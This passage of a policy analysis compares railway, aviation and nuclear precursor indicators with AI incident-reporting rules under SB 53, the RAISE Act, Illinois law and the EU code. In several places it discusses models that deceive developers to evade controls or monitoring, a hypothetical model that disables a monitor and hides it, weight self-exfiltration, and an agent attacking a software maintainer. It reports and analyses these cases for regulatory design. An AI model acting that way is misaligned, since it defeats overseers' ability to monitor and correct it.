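Serious train accidents in Britain are too rare for a yearly count to show whether the railway is getting safer. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, therefore tracks smaller events in its Precursor Indicator Model (PIM). According to RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk*, the model has 60 precursors, and RSSB updates 44 of them from the industry's incident database. The precursors include trains passing red signals, objects on the line and wheels slipping on the rails.

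RSSB's *An Overview of The Precursor Indicator Model* explains that analysts calibrate the indicator against a separate Safety Risk Model, which estimates the harm from railway accidents. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Indicator = sum over all precursor types of (number of events × average harm per event)

RSSB measures harm in fatalities and weighted injuries, with ten major injuries counting as much as one death. In the invented example below, the number of events falls by a tenth but the indicator rises by a tenth, because the more dangerous type has become more common:

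| Invented precursor | Average harm per event | Events in year 1 | Events in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train passes a red signal | 0.002 | 250 | 200 |
| Broken rail | 0.01 | 50 | 70 |
| Total events | | 300 | 270 |
| Indicator | | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Collier, in *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model*, adds that the tool scales past events to account for traffic growth and lets managers view the results by region. Collier credits the common scale for deaths and injuries with making the data "precise and robust", but the scale only makes different kinds of harm comparable and cannot correct a wrong estimate of how often a broken rail leads to a derailment.

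The average harm per event includes the conditional probability that an event of that type leads to an accident. But because it is an average for the type, an analyst cannot use it to judge how close one particular train came to a collision. For the same reason, it would be a poor way to decide whether a single AI event is a precursor. It is better suited to following trends across thousands of events.

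The railway's method also depends on a full risk model, which AI lacks. According to ORR, the rail regulator, RSSB updates its Safety Risk Model in full about every 18 months. An AI regulator would have to ask experts for the weights, so the indicator would track their opinions multiplied by the number of reports. The regulator would also have to know how much AI systems were in use, because if unauthorized actions by AI agents doubled while the number of agents grew tenfold, the average agent would be taking fewer of them. The method could work sooner for frequent harms, such as agents deleting files, where developers could measure the average damage directly.

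Reporting has to be consistent as well. Tamuz warns that in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots report dangerous events voluntarily, changes in the number of reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. An AI indicator built on voluntary reports could also rise simply because one company had become more candid.

### How well raters agree

Barrier scoring and NASA's grading both depend on different people judging the same event similarly. In the most relevant study, *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) gave 12 real events to 10 accident investigators at a large European airline. The investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk, and their agreement was only low to moderate. Karanikas and Kaspers also tested 14 experienced pilots with software that weights expert judgment, and found that only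 four could reliably serve as experts. They advised organizations not to confuse experience with expertise and to train staff in published methods for expert judgment.

The investigators did not use the European scheme. Its fixed list of barriers may produce better agreement than an open question about risk, but its first step also requires the analyst to name a likely accident, which is close to what the investigators disagreed about. A detailed list of categories doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested a standard system for classifying the human causes of incidents in military air traffic control. Agreement was low among both the controllers and the human-factors specialists who assigned incidents to its categories.

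Experts may do better at ranking risks than at assigning them to levels. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) found that expert helicopter pilots' views of relative risk matched the true relative frequencies more closely than candidate pilots' views did. But pilots hear about helicopter incidents throughout their careers, and nobody has had comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

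European aviation deals with disagreement over scores partly by establishing whose score is final. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021), the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency reviews each score, changes it if necessary and endorses it. Accident investigators may also score an event again, and Pelchen-Medwed recommends that each country decide in advance whose score takes precedence. Each event then has a single official score, although the reviewer may be no more accurate than the first analyst.

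Before adopting any of these methods, an AI regulator could measure how well reviewers agree when using it. Several reviewers could independently score the same 20 or 30 past events, and the regulator could check how often their scores matched. It would also need to know how far apart the scores were and which barriers caused the differences, because one badly defined barrier is much easier to fix than general disagreement.

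### Whether the rankings foretell accidents

Near-accidents have sometimes given clear warning of later accidents. Tamuz describes how analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and nobody acted until the turbulence had caused several accidents. The analysts had found the danger by spotting a pattern in the reports, without using a numerical score.

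Cases like this one and the two shuttle disasters were identified by looking back after an accident, so they don't show how many equally alarming patterns led to no accident. For a proper test, analysts would have to record their scores first and then check whether the highest-scoring types of event produced more accidents in later years. Collier reports no such test of the railway indicator, and Maggio and colleagues report none for the NASA grades. EU countries had to submit their first reports on the aviation scheme by 31 March 2026, but the regulation requires them only to report on its use, not to compare scores with later accidents.

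Aviation authorities could test the barrier weights sooner than the scores as a whole. If the weight for warning systems is right, about 1 in 32 of the conflicts that reach an alarm should get past it. Checking this would require records of the conflicts that alarms stopped as well as those they missed, but people are less likely to report an event that ended early. AI developers may have an advantage because software can log every attempt that reaches a barrier. A developer with such logs could count how many harmful requests its filter stopped and how many of the rest its account reviewers caught, though it would miss the requests that neither recognized.

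## What AI reporting rules count as a dangerous event short of catastrophe

Legislators had no risk model when they decided which AI events companies must report. Three American states and the European Union now have rules for the most advanced AI models, and most of these rules apply only once an event has hurt someone or damaged something. The two main exceptions are a clause in all three state laws about models that deceive their developers and a European rule about stolen model weights.

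### How the laws define catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

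- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate (2026) adopted the same definition when it amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also contains this definition.

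An analyst could use this definition as an end state, because it gives numbers for deaths and damage. Both numbers fall in the second-lowest of six bands on the severity scale that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed. But the definition also has a condition about human oversight. People approved the main steps of the September 2025 espionage campaign, so a far more destructive cyberattack run the same way might not count as a catastrophe under these laws.

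The EU AI Act has no such numbers. Its term "systemic risk" covers serious and potentially widespread effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Two analysts could easily disagree about whether an outcome qualifies, so a probability of reaching that outcome would mean little.

### The events that companies must report

The three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in nearly identical words. An event qualifies if:

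- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

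Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Under these laws, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves have not yet hurt anybody. California's legislators narrowed the list through late amendments that limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

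All three laws also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies only when the event is already a critical safety incident, so it does not serve as an early warning.

| Rule | In force | What a company must report before physical harm or damage | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
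| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |

### An increase in risk without a number

The deception clause is the closest equivalent in AI law to the NRC's ΔCDP. Both concern a rise in the probability of a defined end state, and an event can qualify under either even if it caused no harm. But the state laws give no numerical threshold for "materially", no baseline and no period over which to measure the rise.

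Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause a catastrophe within a year. It then discovers that the model switched off a monitoring program and hid this from the staff, and it raises the estimate to 3 in 10,000. The increase sounds material because the risk has tripled, but the company's lawyers could argue that 2 in 10,000 is too small to matter. Under the NRC's threshold of one in a million, the event would clearly count, because the increase is 200 times the threshold.

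The choice of baseline could also reward a company for having expected its models to deceive it. NRC analysts compare the risk at a plant with a broken generator to the risk at the same plant in working order. Suppose an AI company instead compares the risk after an incident with its own earlier estimate. If it already expected deception, its estimate may hardly change, and it might not have to report the incident. A company that had assumed its model was honest would have to report the same behavior. A regulator could avoid this by telling both companies to compare the model with one that does not deceive.

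The word "demonstrates" suggests that an incident can qualify by revealing a danger that already existed. The model may have been just as dangerous for months before anyone noticed, much as the reactor head at Davis-Besse had been corroding for years. NRC analysts calculate a reactor's risk while the fault existed and do not lower it because of a later repair. By that standard, a developer could not argue that an incident doesn't count because it has since retrained the model and the risk is no longer higher.

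The clause also requires the model to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The laws do not define "deceptive techniques", and a model that openly ignores its controls may not be using any. The laws exclude deception in a test designed to bring out this behavior, but they apparently still cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its programming skill.

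### Who would judge the increase

The developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident. In California it has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a company that is still studying the risk could argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay, because their 72-hour deadline starts once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Seventy-two hours is too short for a detailed calculation like the NRC's, so the developer will have to judge quickly.

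California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but none of the state AI laws expressly requires a company to record why it decided not to report an event. Officials would therefore normally see only the cases in which the company had already found a material increase in risk. Nuclear plants report events to the NRC when they meet physical or procedural criteria, and the NRC's own analysts then work out the risk. Under the state AI laws, companies assess the risk first, so a company that understands its model poorly will tend to report less.

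A court could eventually decide what "materially" means. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

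New York has a quicker way to clarify the clause. An office in its Department of Financial Services will run the program and can write rules to implement the law, including extra reporting requirements, and it could publish a numerical threshold or a list of examples. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

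Illinois will add annual outside audits starting in 2028, under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents. They could so examine how the company applies the deception clause, though the law does not require them to review each decision.

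### The broader test that New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act used a test of increased risk for many more events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports. That version required developers to report four kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage:

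- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

This was much closer to a definition of a precursor. It covered events that staff could recognize, including failed barriers, if they had made catastrophe more likely. The increase did not have to be material, so even a small one could have counted if the evidence was good. It still set no numerical threshold, and a company could have argued that a failed control had not raised the risk because other controls remained.

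The legislature replaced this text before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the change could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. But the amendment removed New York's requirement to report stolen weights and failed controls before they caused injury.

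### The European rules

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in the administration of justice, will have to report these incidents to national authorities. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* summarizes the draft guidance that the Commission published in September 2025. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules begin to apply to many high-risk systems on 2 December 2027, and to those built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

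Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have their own duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, though they may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than the Act. A company that signs it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The code counts the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as such a breach, whether a thief takes the weights or the model copies itself out of secure storage. The company must also report if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach.

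A harmless theft of model weights probably still counts as a serious incident, because the code lists this kind of theft explicitly. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats it as reportable. A company could argue otherwise, because the code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention stolen weights.

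The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which is as loose as the OECD's "plausibly". Companies do not have to report a near miss by itself, but the regulator can learn of one indirectly. Before releasing a model, a company must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update that explanation if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" it, and the code gives near misses as an example. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

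The company must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. It could write that the explanation fails if its bioweapon filter is off for more than a day. Staff could check such a condition without estimating a probability, and the AI Office could later see whether the company had kept to it. But each company writes its own list, and one that wants few updates has a reason to keep the conditions vague.

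The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which could supply the baseline that the state laws lack. But companies may give these estimates in words such as "moderate", so an event could raise the risk several times over without changing the estimate.

### How the rules would treat particular events

The differences are easiest to see with specific events. The table applies the current texts to several cases discussed earlier and two invented ones.

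| Event | Three state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| State hackers use a model to attack about 30 targets and break into a few | No report without catastrophic harm | Report within 5 days if a breach is serious |
| A company's bioweapon filter is off for 11 months on one platform | No report | Possible update of the risk explanation |
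| A biologist gets real help with a weapon, and police stop the plan | No report | Possible update of the risk explanation |
| A model hides from its developer that it disabled a monitor | Report if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Possible update of the risk explanation |

The biologist case is the most worrying. With the invented figures used earlier, it had a 1.5-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, which makes it a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. None of the state laws would require the developer to report it as a critical safety incident.

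### Ten incidents and an eight-step test

Gomez and colleagues tested a different way of selecting events. They drew up a series of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, based on existing rules for AI, public health, finance and other fields. An assessor works through them in order:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The law does not exclude the field, as it may for military uses.
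3. The incident involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control.
4. The incident shares a cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. The harm is of a recognized type and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident requires several countries to work together.
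7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to the highest response, "escalate", even if it has harmed no one. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. The other outcomes are "alert", which means sharing information or offering help, and "discard".

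The team applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including the 2025 espionage campaign and the sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database of the AI agent platform Moltbook, where they found 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

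The team discarded the remaining three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Authorities had stopped the plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Confirmed help from an AI model would have led to immediate escalation, so the result depended on a fact that the developer was best placed to check. The NRC rarely has this problem. For example, its analysts could calculate the danger of the power loss at South Texas before anyone had established what caused the fire.

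Another discarded case shows a limit of the first criterion. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treated the AI as a possible means of detection rather than a cause. A precursor program would record a failed barrier when a safeguard detected a danger but did not lead to action.

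The test is a useful trial of the design but weak evidence that the design works. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged them without an independent list of right answers, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The scoring of the deepfakes is also hard to follow. The paper says the severity criterion caught them once the assessor had grouped the images, but also reports that they did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm.

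### The case against waiting for harm

Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize existing law for requiring confirmed harm even where the developer cannot see harm. A company may notice that someone has stolen its weights or obtained help with a weapon, but what happens next is outside its systems. They would require early escalation when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organization can see both the danger and its results. The second condition is a conditional probability without a number. Their short list of named events avoids this problem, because an assessor who finds that weights were stolen does not have to estimate a probability.

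The paper wrongly says that under SB 53 a theft of weights counts if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers, where it only helps determine which employees are protected. The definition that governs reports to the state leaves out property damage, so the gap the paper criticizes is wider than it describes.

They also say that SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion leave out moderate harm. Those thresholds apply to catastrophic risks, but a single injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. They call the deception clause the only current trigger that applies without confirmed harm, but the EU code's rule on stolen weights does too. They are right that SB 53 has no provision for adding up small incidents that share a cause.

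One proposal for harm that builds up gradually is to set a normal level and escalate when the rate rises well above it. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a regulator could require a report if that share doubled. This approach would need common definitions and several years of data, and it would work for frequent harms rather than for rare precursors to a catastrophe.

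### What regulators would learn from the reports

A precursor definition is useful only if people who can apply it learn about the events. The nuclear program receives mandatory reports in a standard form and publishes them. A state AI report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in most cases, whether the company was using the model internally. An analyst could not tell from this which safeguards had failed and which were still working.

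The EU code requires much more. A full report includes the chain of events, the inputs that led to the model's output, any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed, and any related pattern of near misses. Because such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, the code requires companies to keep track of it beforehand. These are most of the facts an analyst would need to set up a precursor calculation, but the final report is not due until 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

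California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Some secrecy is sensible when a report describes how to defeat a safeguard. But the ASP program improved partly because plant owners and outside experts could challenge its analyses, and nobody will be able to do that with anonymous summaries.

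Penalties may also discourage reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine American industries with strong safety reporting, found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims require different designs. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system on behalf of the regulator, and pilots trust it partly because NASA cannot punish them. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is uncertain whether this principle will hold in practice. The deception clause requires a company to tell the state that its own model has made a catastrophe more likely, which is hard to admit to an authority that can pass the report to a prosecutor.

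Collecting reports from several sources makes gaps easier to find. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that American aviation reporting captures 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The three AI laws also let the public report incidents, but a member of the public is unlikely to know that a model has deceived its developer.

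### Inspectors and outside evaluators

Even in nuclear power, mandatory reports do not cover every fault, as the generator failure at Waterford showed. The NRC's resident inspectors can notice faults that a plant's owner had no duty to report.

None of these AI rules places a government inspector inside a company, and the closest equivalents are outside auditors and evaluators. In Illinois, annual auditors will be able to see all the materials they reasonably need. Companies that sign the EU code must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

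These evaluators study how a model behaves, not how the company runs it from day to day. They might discover that a model can deceive its developer, but would probably not notice that a filter had been off for a week. The companies also choose these evaluators, whereas NRC inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers. The code bars companies from legal retaliation against evaluators who follow its conditions, but SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who disagreed with a company's decision not to report a deceptive model could use California's public reporting channel, but would have to consider any confidentiality agreement first.
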